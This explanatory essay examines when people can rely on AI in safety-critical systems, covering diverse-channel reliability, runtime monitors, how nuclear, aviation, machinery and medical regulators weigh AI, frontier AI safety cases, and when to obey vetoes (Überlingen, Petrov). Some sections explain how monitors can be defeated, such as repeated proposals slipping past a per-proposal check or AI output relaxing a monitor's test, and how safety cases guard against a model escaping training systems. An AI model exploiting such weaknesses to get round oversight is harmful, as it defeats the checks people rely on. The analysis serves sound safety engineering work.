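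Nobody has to understand channel A to use this result. By the 3/n rule, supporting a failure probability of 10^-5 for A alone would take 300,000 failure-free tests, but supporting 10^-3 takes only 3,000. Even someone who knew nothing about A and assumed it would always fail could put the risk at no more than p_B, or 1 in 100.

However, both channels may depend on the same faulty sensor or the same mistaken idea of what the plant needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance for common causes and suggest 10^-5 as a cautious figure, which doubles the total in the example to about 2 × 10^-5. Better channels cannot bring the total below this allowance. If p_A and p_B were both 10^-4, their product would be 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5.

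Assessors are also unsure of p_A and p_B themselves. Littlewood and Rushby report a rule for handling this, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If someone is 95% confident that p_A is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that p_B is below 10^-4, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the product is below 10^-8.

### Why must the second channel be so simple?

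The multiplication helps only if B has a real chance of being perfect. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) defines perfect software as software that will never fail in a particular environment. Zhao thinks this is possible for sufficiently simple software, though nobody can be certain of it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible after thorough testing and formal verification. If B fails even once in the final tests, the claim about p_B no longer holds and the engineers must replace the whole channel.

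A large neural network would almost never meet that rule. If B is certain to be imperfect, p_B is 1, and the formula gives only A's failure rate.

Keeping B simple means leaving out useful things. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood describe a backup channel for a control system that must always respond in time. The main channel also monitors equipment health and collects data, but the backup does only the critical calculations. The backup starts tasks only at set times and avoids many of the processor's advanced features, which wastes computing power but lets engineers calculate the longest time each task could take.

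Designers don't always keep backups this simple. Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

If B is too complex to be perfect, multiplying the two programs' failure rates gives the chance that both fail together only if they fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in an experiment with several separately developed versions of a program. According to Burns and Littlewood, the results comprehensively rejected it.

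Two programs can fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest, partly because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails on 10% of the hard ones and never on the easy ones. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 1% of the hard demands, or once in 10,000 demands overall. That is 100 times as often as the one in 1,000,000 we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates. A perfect channel avoids this problem because it handles the hard demands too.

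The second program in this example still makes the system ten times more reliable, and Knight and Leveson also found considerable benefits on average. But engineers usually can't tell how much the failures of a particular pair of programs will overlap. The same problem arises when one neural network monitors another. The second network may catch many mistakes, but without evidence about which cases both networks get wrong, nobody can multiply their error rates to find how often both will fail.

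### When the monitor tests for the wrong thing

A monitor can meet its specification and still do harm, as the braking logic did at Warsaw. On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300, American Airlines Flight 903, went into a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll reading above 40 degrees a second as a sign that a data link had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor's alarm reset the link, and the instrument screens went blank for a while as the pilots were trying to recover.

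A fast roll was a poor sign of a broken data link. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the safety argument for the whole system, rather than from the detailed requirements for one component.

In February 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines over Europe. There was plenty of fuel in other tanks, but a faulty computer could not get its commands to the pumps. A separate device detected low fuel, but the warning computer ignored that device's signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. A monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

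### Can engineers change the AI without repeating the safety argument?

If the monitor and fallback provide the safety, engineers should be able to retrain or replace the AI without assessing safety from scratch. This would remove a serious weakness of track records, which may no longer apply after an update. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a draft mathematical paper, examines when this works. The "generator" is whatever proposes the actions, such as a language model.

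They find that one common design breaks the separation. Suppose a monitor tests each proposal separately and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones, and the AI offers another proposal after each rejection. The table shows the chance that the monitor accepts at least one proposal when all of them are unsafe and its mistakes are independent.

| Proposals tried | Chance that an unsafe one gets through |
|---|---|
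| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Ordinary retrying is enough to raise the risk that an unsafe action gets past the monitor, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Retrying would not raise this risk if the monitor always caught either every attempt or none, but engineers would need evidence for that.

The monitor should work out the whole set of permitted actions before it considers any proposal. Its 5% error rate must then be the chance that this set contains any unsafe action. The AI can make any number of proposals for that decision without raising the risk of an unsafe action above 5%.

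The AI must also have no way to control the machine except through the monitor, and its output must not be able to relax the monitor's test. A monitor that waived the test whenever the AI reported high confidence would give no protection against an overconfident AI. Finally, engineers need a separate argument that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it.

If the monitor uses fixed arithmetic, as the warehouse robot's does, the remaining risk comes from the measurements and the design. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the true distance or speed goes outside the range the monitor allows for at any point in a shift, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument for the brakes is wrong. The risk of a collision during that shift is then at most 2 in 10,000, whichever AI drives the robot. A worse AI would make the robot brake more often and deliver fewer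 parcels.

Wan and colleagues also prove that no monitor can make up for information its sensors don't provide. Suppose the robot brakes only half as well on a wet floor, and its sensors can't detect whether the floor is wet. If the wall is 11 metres away, speeding up requires 7.2 metres on a dry floor but about 12.3 on a wet one. A monitor that allows this action 90% of the time on dry floors will allow it just as often on wet ones.

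In general, α + β + δ must be at least 1, where α is the chance of allowing the action when it is unsafe, β is the chance of blocking it when it is safe, and δ measures how well the available information separates the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The designers could keep the floor dry, or allow only actions that are safe on both floors. The same speed would need 10 metres on a wet floor, so the monitor could allow that speed when 10 metres are available, without knowing whether the floor is wet.

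### Harm that has no simple measurement

Wan and colleagues leave open how engineers work out which actions are safe. For the robot, engineers can use physics, and for a pressure trip, they can calculate what the coolant system can withstand. Zheng and colleagues want independent checks on an AI model's outputs wherever people can formally specify what counts as correct, but people can rarely do this for advice, research or code.

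The Therac-20's interlocks checked only a small part of what makes radiotherapy safe. They could keep the beam off when the machine was set up wrongly, but they couldn't check whether the doctor had prescribed the right dose or aimed at the right place. If an AI system planned the treatment, the same interlocks would still prevent some of the worst accidents, but the patient would also be relying on the AI's plan, which the interlocks wouldn't check.

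A simple mechanism can stop a program written by AI from deleting files outside one folder, but it can't check whether the program calculates a customer's tax correctly. Someone would first need to write down the tax rules precisely enough to test or prove the program against them, and those written rules might be as complicated as the program itself.

Developers can use a second AI system to judge the code instead. It may find many mistakes, but it is not a simple channel that might be perfect. If the first system keeps rewriting its code until the second accepts it, the retry problem also returns.

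Sometimes people can limit the consequences of a bad decision without being able to recognise one. A company that lets an AI system order supplies could block any order that would take the month's total above £5,000. The company would then have good reason to believe that the system can't spend more than that in a month, but it would need other evidence that the system was buying the right things.

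## What do safety regulators accept as grounds for relying on AI?

A company that wants to use AI in a dangerous industry usually has to convince a regulator that its safeguards are good enough. The evidence could be an inspection of the system, its track record, a proof about it, or a separate safeguard that works even if the AI fails. Nuclear, aviation, machinery and medical regulators weigh these differently.

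### Nuclear power

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) set out a shared view in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and that approval by one would not commit the others.

Safety regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. If an AI system helps to design safety equipment, engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. If it controls a reactor, people may not have time to check its output. In that case, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage when it doesn't.

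Even an apparently low-risk use of AI can affect safety. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyzes maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor more often and puts extra demands on its protection system.

CNSC, ONR and NRC write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance. The first claim seems too strong for a narrow network that no longer changes. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and ONR highly recommends statistical testing for ordinary computer-based safety systems. But the rule requires realistic test demands, and engineers often don't know which differences between a test and a real emergency would affect a network's output.

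The three regulators therefore focus mainly on the equipment around the AI. They suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside it and having conventional systems restrict its outputs to a safe range. They also note that reactor operators can memorise conventional logic circuits and easily notice when one is not working. Operators who can't follow an AI system may second-guess everything it does or trust it so completely that they stop checking it.

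A plant cannot easily solve the problem by adding more computers. ONR tells its inspectors to be wary of plants that combine several small reliability claims for low-integrity computer systems. A plant should claim no better than about one failure in ten for all these systems together, unless it justifies them as full safety systems. For example, if three monitors each miss one fault in five, the plant could not simply multiply the rates and claim that all three miss only one fault in 125.

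In the United States, the Southwest Research Institute reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations and more than 500 guides to see whether they could accommodate AI. The commission summarises the 2024 result as "generally sufficient". The institute found possible gaps in 71 guides, many of which assume that a person will carry out a test or take an action. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the regulations mostly let applicants choose how to do their calculations, but call for physics-based models of emergency core cooling and of how easily reactor metal fractures.

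An AI protection system would not necessarily be easy to license, despite the phrase "generally sufficient." The institute expected any AI in a safety system to go through full testing, including tests of what happens when the software malfunctions. It also wanted a fail-safe design that detects unfamiliar inputs and strange outputs and stops errors from spreading.

A year later, the NRC had still not decided what form its guidance should take. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) reports that its staff had considered nine options and ranked new regulations and reliance on industry AI standards among the least desirable. Dennis noted that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete. In May 2026 the NRC was still developing a framework for machine learning that monitors equipment condition.

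Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise, organised by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, in which regulators, plant operators and technologists worked through an imaginary application for an AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data. They considered being able to explain an AI system's output insufficient for uses with serious consequences. They suggested having fixed rules or physics models corroborate the AI, or using the AI only to supplement conventional analysis.

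If an AI system keeps learning, its earlier test results may no longer apply. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), the safety consultancy Adelard advised ONR that a plant would have to show that every possible change in the system's behaviour was safe. Adelard thinks this is probably infeasible in most cases, so its report mostly considers models that stop learning before installation.

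### Aviation

Aviation regulators judge a model in large part by how developers build and test it. The European regulator, EASA, calls its approach *learning assurance*. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, control the training, and verify the trained model against its requirements. They then check that the model still behaves correctly on the aircraft's computer.

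This resembles the assessment of the software at Sizewell B, where assessors used evidence about the development process to compensate for incomplete testing, but those assessors could also read the code. EASA accepts that people may not be able to understand well enough how a model works, and asks developers to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

EASA's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It leaves more autonomous systems for later and excludes models that keep learning in service. In late 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications and took comments on them into 2026.

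SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing airborne AI. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, still described it as "in development" in November.

*GURU* promotes its developers' own product, in which fixed rules check an AI system's proposals and validated physics models make the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues claim that nuclear and aviation guidance "now requires this pattern". This claim is too strong because the joint nuclear paper isn't guidance and the aviation standard isn't finished. They have better support for their observation that regulators in several fields favour an independent monitor, hard limits and a person who can override the AI.

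An AI system's authority can also vary from task to task. In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), the FAA proposed four categories for dividing each task between the automation and the pilot. The FAA began using AI in an airspace management system in September 2026, but air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### Machinery and industrial control

The main international standard for industrial safety electronics, IEC 61508, advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. That advice goes back to the standard's first edition, from 1998. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, takes a more detailed approach. It asks what part the AI plays, from making decisions within a safety function to being so well separated that it cannot affect one. It also asks how well engineers can check the technology:

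- For some AI, existing safety standards are enough.
- For other AI, engineers need extra methods but can identify them.
- For the rest, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

The report describes these classes but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn them into requirements.

European law is stricter. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, an independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", so manufacturers can't certify it themselves. It isn't entirely clear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

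The regulation also bars self-evolving control systems from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must record data about its safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. Anyone who later changes the machine in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and thereby adds a new danger, takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment.

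The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI safety components, such as managing risks, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

### Medicine

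The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of them opaque neural networks that read scans. For most of these, the manufacturer had to show that the device was as safe and effective as one already on sale. Manufacturers describe the software and the data behind it, but they mainly have to show how accurate it is, often by testing it on stored images that experts have already read. They don't have to show why the network gives a particular answer.

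In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It decides whether a patient needs to see a specialist, without a doctor having to read the photographs. In a trial with 900 patients, it caught about 87% of those with the disease and cleared about 90% of those without it. Patients it clears are told to come back in 12 months, when another test may catch disease that the first one missed.

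This is more authority than nuclear or aviation regulators are currently considering for AI in a critical role, and it was granted on a record that would be far too weak to justify using AI for a reactor trip. Most of the other devices only advise a doctor.

Manufacturers normally need new authorisation to make a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer sets out what it may change, how it will test each new version and what results the version must achieve. A hospital then has some evidence about an update before using it, but only about what the planned tests cover.

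### The four fields compared

| Field | Main evidence | Authority the AI may have | If the model changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Separate safeguards | Advice that people can check, or control backed by a more robust system | Earlier evidence may no longer apply | Joint paper is not binding; the NRC is still working on guidance |
| Aviation | Inspection of development and testing, plus separate safeguards | Assisting people or working with them | Developers must verify it again; no learning in service | EASA guidance exists; SAE and EUROCAE standard in development |
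| Machinery (EU) | Independent inspection, plus fixed limits | Safety functions within a defined task and space | New assessment if an unforeseen change adds danger | Regulation applies from January 2027 |
| Medicine (US) | Record in trials and tests | From advising a doctor to deciding on a referral alone | New authorisation, or tests under a plan approved in advance | In force |

None of the four relies mainly on formal proof.

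The differences may exist because medical researchers can count outcomes, while people must trust a reactor's protection system before the emergency it is designed for, which may not happen for decades. About 200 patients in the IDx-DR trial had the disease, enough to estimate a miss rate of 13% to within about 5 percentage points. Researchers can also follow patients for years, as they did in the MASAI trial, to find cancers that screening missed.

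But engineers can simulate thousands of rare emergencies, as they did for Sizewell B. The strictness of the target matters more than the rarity of the emergencies. Even if IDx-DR had caught the disease in all 200 patients, the 3/n rule would only have supported a miss rate below 1.5%. That is 150 times the lowest failure rate that British regulators allow anyone to claim for a computer-based protection system, which is 1 in 10,000.

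A track record may not be sufficient grounds for relying on a safety system, even when the system acts often enough to build one up quickly. The light beam that stops a factory press when a worker reaches in might have to act 100 times a day, or 30,000 times in 300 days. A regulator could wait for that record, but a worker could lose a hand each time the beam failed. Medicine does not rely on records alone either where one error can kill. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine needed hardware safeguards even though most of its treatments had gone well.

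Regulators can also compare an AI system with what people would use instead. Many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations, so a program that catches 87% of cases in an ordinary clinic could help them. A reactor already has simple voting logic that engineers can check in every case, so an opaque replacement would have to offer something that the simple logic can't. Medical regulators can use a system's record as evidence because its outcomes can be counted, but whether they accept that record as enough depends more on the harm from each error and the quality of the alternative.

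### Safety cases for frontier AI

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models have begun to write *safety cases* like the one for Sizewell B. The main claim of a safety case is that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The writers divide this claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each.

For example, a developer might claim that a new model won't cause a disaster during training, on the following grounds:

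| Smaller claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The model cannot reach outside computers | Experts tried to break out of the training system and failed |
| Staff will notice if it tries | Monitors caught staged attempts |
| Staff can stop it in time | Staff practised shutting the system down |

If the argument needs all three claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%. Setting the argument out like this lets a critic see which claim is weakest and lets people combine different kinds of evidence. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four main arguments a developer could make. The first three are that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, and that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities. The fourth, for much more powerful systems, is that people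 can defer to credible AI advisers.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should come before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable new models. This timing makes sense because a model that can use tools may do harm during training. But before training starts, nobody can test the new model, look inside it or prove anything about it, so the developer has to rely on predictions from earlier models and on separate safeguards, such as isolated computers and rules about when to stop. Developers cannot predict what a model will learn to do as reliably as engineers can calculate the pressure that an unbuilt coolant system will withstand.

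A developer's own staff write the safety case, and its managers decide whether it is good enough. No US agency licenses training runs the way the NRC licenses reactors, so none has to approve the case before training starts. Outside experts can examine the case if the developer lets them. In the EU, companies that have signed a code of practice for the most capable models must report their risk assessments to the European Commission's AI Office before they put a model on the market, but most of the training is over by then.

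Outside review does not always catch the errors in a safety case. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had prepared a safety case for it, and an independent adviser had supported the case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people responsible had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years.

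## Is it safer to defer to a veto than to an action?

One way to give an AI system limited authority is to let it stop things but not start them. A hospital might let an AI system block a prescription, for example, but not write one. An output that stops or forbids an action is a *veto*. A reactor trip is also a veto, and operators obey it partly because a needless shutdown does relatively little harm. If an AI system's needless vetoes also do relatively little harm, people could be justified in obeying its vetoes on much weaker evidence than they would need to act on its recommendations.

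### How sure do people need to be?

Let q be the chance that the AI's veto is correct. Suppose that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and that ignoring a correct veto does 1,000. The average harm is then 1 − q from obeying the veto and 1,000q from ignoring it. Obeying is better when 1,000q is greater than 1 − q, which is true when q is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

Suppose the AI recommends an action that gains 1 unit if the AI is right and loses 1,000 if it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability q, the expected gain from acting is q and the expected loss is 1,000 × (1 − q). The gain exceeds the loss only if q is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

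These thresholds also determine how much doubt justifies going against the AI. To override the veto, people would need to be 99.9% sure that it was wrong, but they would need only a 0.1% doubt to refuse the recommended action. A feeling that the AI is mistaken can therefore be a good reason for refusing the action, even though it is a poor reason for overriding the veto.

The chance that a veto is right can be far lower than the system's overall accuracy. Suppose one prescription in 10,000 is dangerous, and an AI system blocks 90% of dangerous prescriptions and 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 prescriptions, it blocks about 500 safe ones and, on average, 0.9 dangerous ones. Only about 0.18% of its vetoes are right, but that is above the threshold. The needless delays do about 500 units of harm, while the correct vetoes prevent an average of 900. If the system blocked 10% of safe prescriptions,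 the delays would do about 1,000 units of harm, and the hospital would do better to ignore it.

By the 3/n rule, the hospital could support the claim that the system catches at least 90% of dangerous prescriptions by testing it on 30 known dangerous ones, provided it catches them all. A few hundred ordinary prescriptions would give a fair estimate of how often it blocks safe ones. To act on the system's recommendations at the 99.9% threshold, the hospital would need about 3,000 relevant cases without an error. A veto can therefore deserve deference on evidence that would be too weak to justify an action.

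Staff may still find such a veto hard to obey, because they would see more than 550 needless blocks for every useful one. Even if the vetoes are worth obeying on average, they do no good if people have learned to dismiss them, as the Therac-25 operator had learned to dismiss that machine's stoppages.

### When stopping is cheap

The argument for obeying vetoes holds only if there is a safe state to stop in, little is lost by getting there and staying there, and people can revisit the decision.

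The last condition often makes the second one true. If a pharmacist can resolve a needless block by phoning the doctor, and the call takes two minutes, the pharmacist defers to the AI only for that long. Surgeons, however, have only a few hours to transplant a donated heart. If an AI system wrongly rejects the heart and they spend a day investigating, they can no longer use it, and the patient loses that transplant.

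The general threshold for obeying a veto is c/(c + h), where c is the loss from a needless stop and h is the harm that a correct stop prevents. The table shows how the threshold rises with c when h stays at 1,000.

| Cost of a needless stop | Chance of being right needed to obey |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 500 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

The hospital's prescription system, with 0.18% of its vetoes right, would fail this test badly if a needless stop cost even 10.

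A veto can also fail to leave a system in a safe state. At Warsaw the interlock blocked braking that the aircraft needed, and at Three Mile Island the operators erred by stopping a pump. Whether it is safe to defer to an output depends on the condition it leaves the system in, however its designers have worded it.

### When a needless stop does harm

An unnecessary safety action can start an accident, even in a nuclear plant, where people think of such actions as the cautious choice. The NRC tells its reviewers that failing to act may not be the worst way a digital safety system can fail. Its example is a defect that starts only one division of the emergency core cooling system while the instruments wrongly indicate that the whole system has started. Operators may take longer to understand and correct this than if the system had sent no signal. If nothing starts, they can see that they need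 to start the system themselves, but a false indication that it has started gives them a reason to attend to something else.

A needless safety action usually shows up on the instruments of the equipment it starts, so operators have a chance to correct it. But the NRC warns that a hidden defect may cause a needless action only under particular plant conditions, so it may not appear in the first tests. Some components have more than one safe state. A valve might need to be open to let cooling water in during one accident, and closed to keep radioactive material from escaping in another. An AI system that always closed the valve when in doubt would risk blocking cooling water in the first accident.

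An AI system could create a similar problem by stopping only part of a process. Suppose it shuts off the cooling water to a chemical reactor because it suspects a leak, but the pumps keep feeding in the chemicals that produce the heat. Engineers who give the AI a veto here should make the veto trigger a complete shutdown sequence that they have checked in advance, rather than let the AI choose which parts to stop.

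Automatic emergency braking has the same difficulty. The system monitors for an imminent collision and brakes if the driver hasn't. But a car that brakes hard for a shadow or a bridge can cause a crash behind it, even though stopping sounds safe.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h), one 30 metres behind the other. The front car brakes for no reason, slowing by 8 metres a second every second. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 45 metres in that time, and then brakes just as hard. The 30-metre gap is therefore too short. The cars collide 3.25 seconds after the front car began braking, when the rear car is still going 12 metres a second (43 km/h) faster than the front one.

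If designers rate that crash as half as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent, the car should brake only if the chance of a real obstacle is higher than 33%. On an empty road, needless braking does much less harm, so the car could brake on weaker evidence. Real emergencies are also rare. A car may pass thousands of bridges, signs and parked vehicles for each one, so if the software misreads even a small fraction of these, most of its emergency stops will be false.

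Designers can reduce the harm from a mistake by sounding a warning first, or by braking gently until the evidence improves. But both use up distance the car may need if the obstacle is real.

### Überlingen: no safe state to stop in

An airliner can't stop in mid-air while its crew check whether a warning is right. If two aircraft are on course to collide, at least one has to change course, so a collision-avoidance system often has to command a manoeuvre.

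On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the collision from the flight recorders, radar and radio.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that tracks other aircraft through the radio signals from their transponders. At that height, it alerts the crew about 48 seconds before the expected closest approach and commands a manoeuvre at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

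The Tupolev and the Boeing were both at about 36,000 feet. An air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded it to climb.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins instructing the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
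| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev starts to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A pilot in one of the Tupolev's back seats, who had no official role on the flight, twice pointed out the command to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told the crew that the Boeing was on their right when it was on their left.

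The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision and would have passed well below it. But the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. When one aircraft climbs and the other descends at the standard 1,500 feet a minute, they move apart by 50 feet every second, or 1,000 feet in 20 seconds.

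The BFU concluded that crews must follow a TCAS command without delay, because a pilot has "no better basis" for the decision. TCAS recalculated the time to closest approach every second, while the controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds. The controller also didn't know what TCAS had commanded. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but he didn't hear them.

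The Tupolev's crew did not have a clear rule to follow. Their aircraft manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS command, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. International guidance left pilots free to use their best judgment. The BFU considered this freedom incompatible with a system that works only if everyone obeys it.

The 99.9% threshold does not apply to such a command, because it is meant for cases where people who refuse to act miss only a small gain. When another aircraft is in the way, staying level may be as deadly as a wrong manoeuvre, so the crew should choose whichever option is most likely to work. If the TCAS command has a 95% chance of preventing a collision and the best alternative has an 80% chance, they should obey TCAS, even though 95% would be far too low to justify an optional action with so much at stake.

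Überlingen therefore shows that a command to act can deserve deference. TCAS follows written rules that engineers had examined in advance, so the crew had good grounds to believe its commands were more likely to work than the alternatives. Überlingen doesn't provide such grounds for deferring to an opaque AI system, and people would need to establish them separately.

### Petrov: a false warning and an irreversible action

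On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was in charge of a secret bunker that monitored satellites for signs of a nuclear attack. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then several more. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the total as five and describes Petrov's job as alerting his superiors. The false alarm came at a dangerous time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner (*Nuclear false alarm*, Physics Today, 2016).

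Petrov reported that the alarm was false. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World*, he had a gut feeling that something was wrong, and the satellite system had indeed malfunctioned. He also had better reasons for doubt, since his training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack and radar had not confirmed the launches.

The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war may exaggerate his role. He could not launch missiles himself, and others would have had to decide how to respond to his report. But if he had reported the false warning as real, he would have pushed them towards an action that nobody could undo.

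Some invented numbers can illustrate the effect of his evidence. Suppose the alarm alone made a real attack 10% likely. Suppose also that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance of a real attack then falls to about 0.2%. A nuclear response would have needed near certainty, because a mistaken one would start the war that the warning system was meant to guard against.

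If Petrov had been wrong, his report would have deprived Soviet leaders of some of the few minutes they had to respond. That would have been a serious loss, but radar might still have detected the missiles before they landed. Launching would have ended any chance to use such evidence.

The choices in the two cases were very different, though people could conclude from one that crews should trust the machine and from the other that officers should trust themselves.

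| | Überlingen | Petrov |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of waiting | The aircraft stay on course to collide | More evidence can arrive |
| Cost of acting on a false output | Usually a needless change of height | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Other evidence | A controller with older information | Too few missiles, and no confirmation from radar |
| Better policy | Obey the command | Don't act on the warning alone |

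Petrov's decision would have been reasonable even if the attack had been real, because a military that acted on every satellite warning would eventually act on a false one.

### Silence as permission

A monitor that can only veto still influences what people do when it doesn't veto. If a hospital dispenses every prescription that its AI system doesn't block, then the hospital is treating the lack of a veto as approval, and a missed veto does the same harm as a bad recommendation.

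Suppose an action gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is dangerous, and 1% of such actions are dangerous. People should not take the action without more information, because the risk is ten times the break-even level of about 0.1%. If they act whenever a monitor does not veto, the monitor has to catch at least 90% of the dangerous cases to bring the risk below that level. Its false alarm rate has almost no bearing on this, since a monitor that never vetoed anything would have no false alarms and would still miss every dangerous case.

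A monitor's silence matters less if people would have acted the same way without it. When a pharmacist checks every prescription as carefully as before, an extra monitor can only add protection. But people may check less carefully once they have a monitor. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the prescriptions doctors wrote used to be dangerous. With a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous prescriptions, the doctors take less care, and 1 in 50 is dangerous. The monitor misses a tenth of those, so 1 in 500 prescriptions is dangerous and reaches a patient, twice the rate before.

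Missed vetoes therefore have to be tested separately. Testers have to give the monitor cases they already know to be dangerous and count how many it misses. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, they need about 300 such cases without a miss. A record of 30,000 ordinary prescriptions is not enough if only three of them were dangerous. The test cases must also resemble the dangerous cases that will occur in use.

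A monitor can be silent because someone has switched it off. On the night of the Überlingen accident, technical work on the computers in the Zurich control room disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. The written instructions did not spell out that the alert would be unavailable, and the controller remembered only later that it had been. BFU found that nobody had compensated for the loss with extra vigilance or a second controller. The alert at the Karlsruhe control centre did work, and the centre tried eleven times to telephone Zurich with a warning, but the same technical work had cut off the direct lines.

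An audible alert in Zurich still worked, but nobody in the control room noticed it. The controller had recognised the conflict by then, so BFU did not think the missed alert affected the outcome. But it shows that a veto can also fail because the person who should hear it doesn't notice it.

Engineers can prevent some of these failures by requiring a positive signal before each action, much as a reactor keeps running only while the voltage in its trip circuit stays on. Similarly, a machine could wait for an AI monitor to send an "all clear" before each action, so that it would stay still if the monitor crashed, lost its connection or took too long. This would not help if the monitor was working normally but gave the all clear wrongly.

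### Steering by veto

A system that vetoes every option but one has in effect chosen the action. On both aircraft at Überlingen, the TCAS display was the instrument that shows vertical speed. When TCAS commands a climb, this instrument marks everything from a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to a climb of 1,500 in red, and marks 1,500 to 2,000 in green. Pilots could read the red marking as a ban on descending, staying level or climbing slowly, but its effect is to make them climb. TCAS can also issue a milder restriction, such as "don't descend", which leaves the crew free to stay level or climb.

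A series of vetoes can also add up to a choice. If an AI system may veto one of the two turns at each of ten junctions, it can send a driver along any of 1,024 routes without ever recommending a turn.

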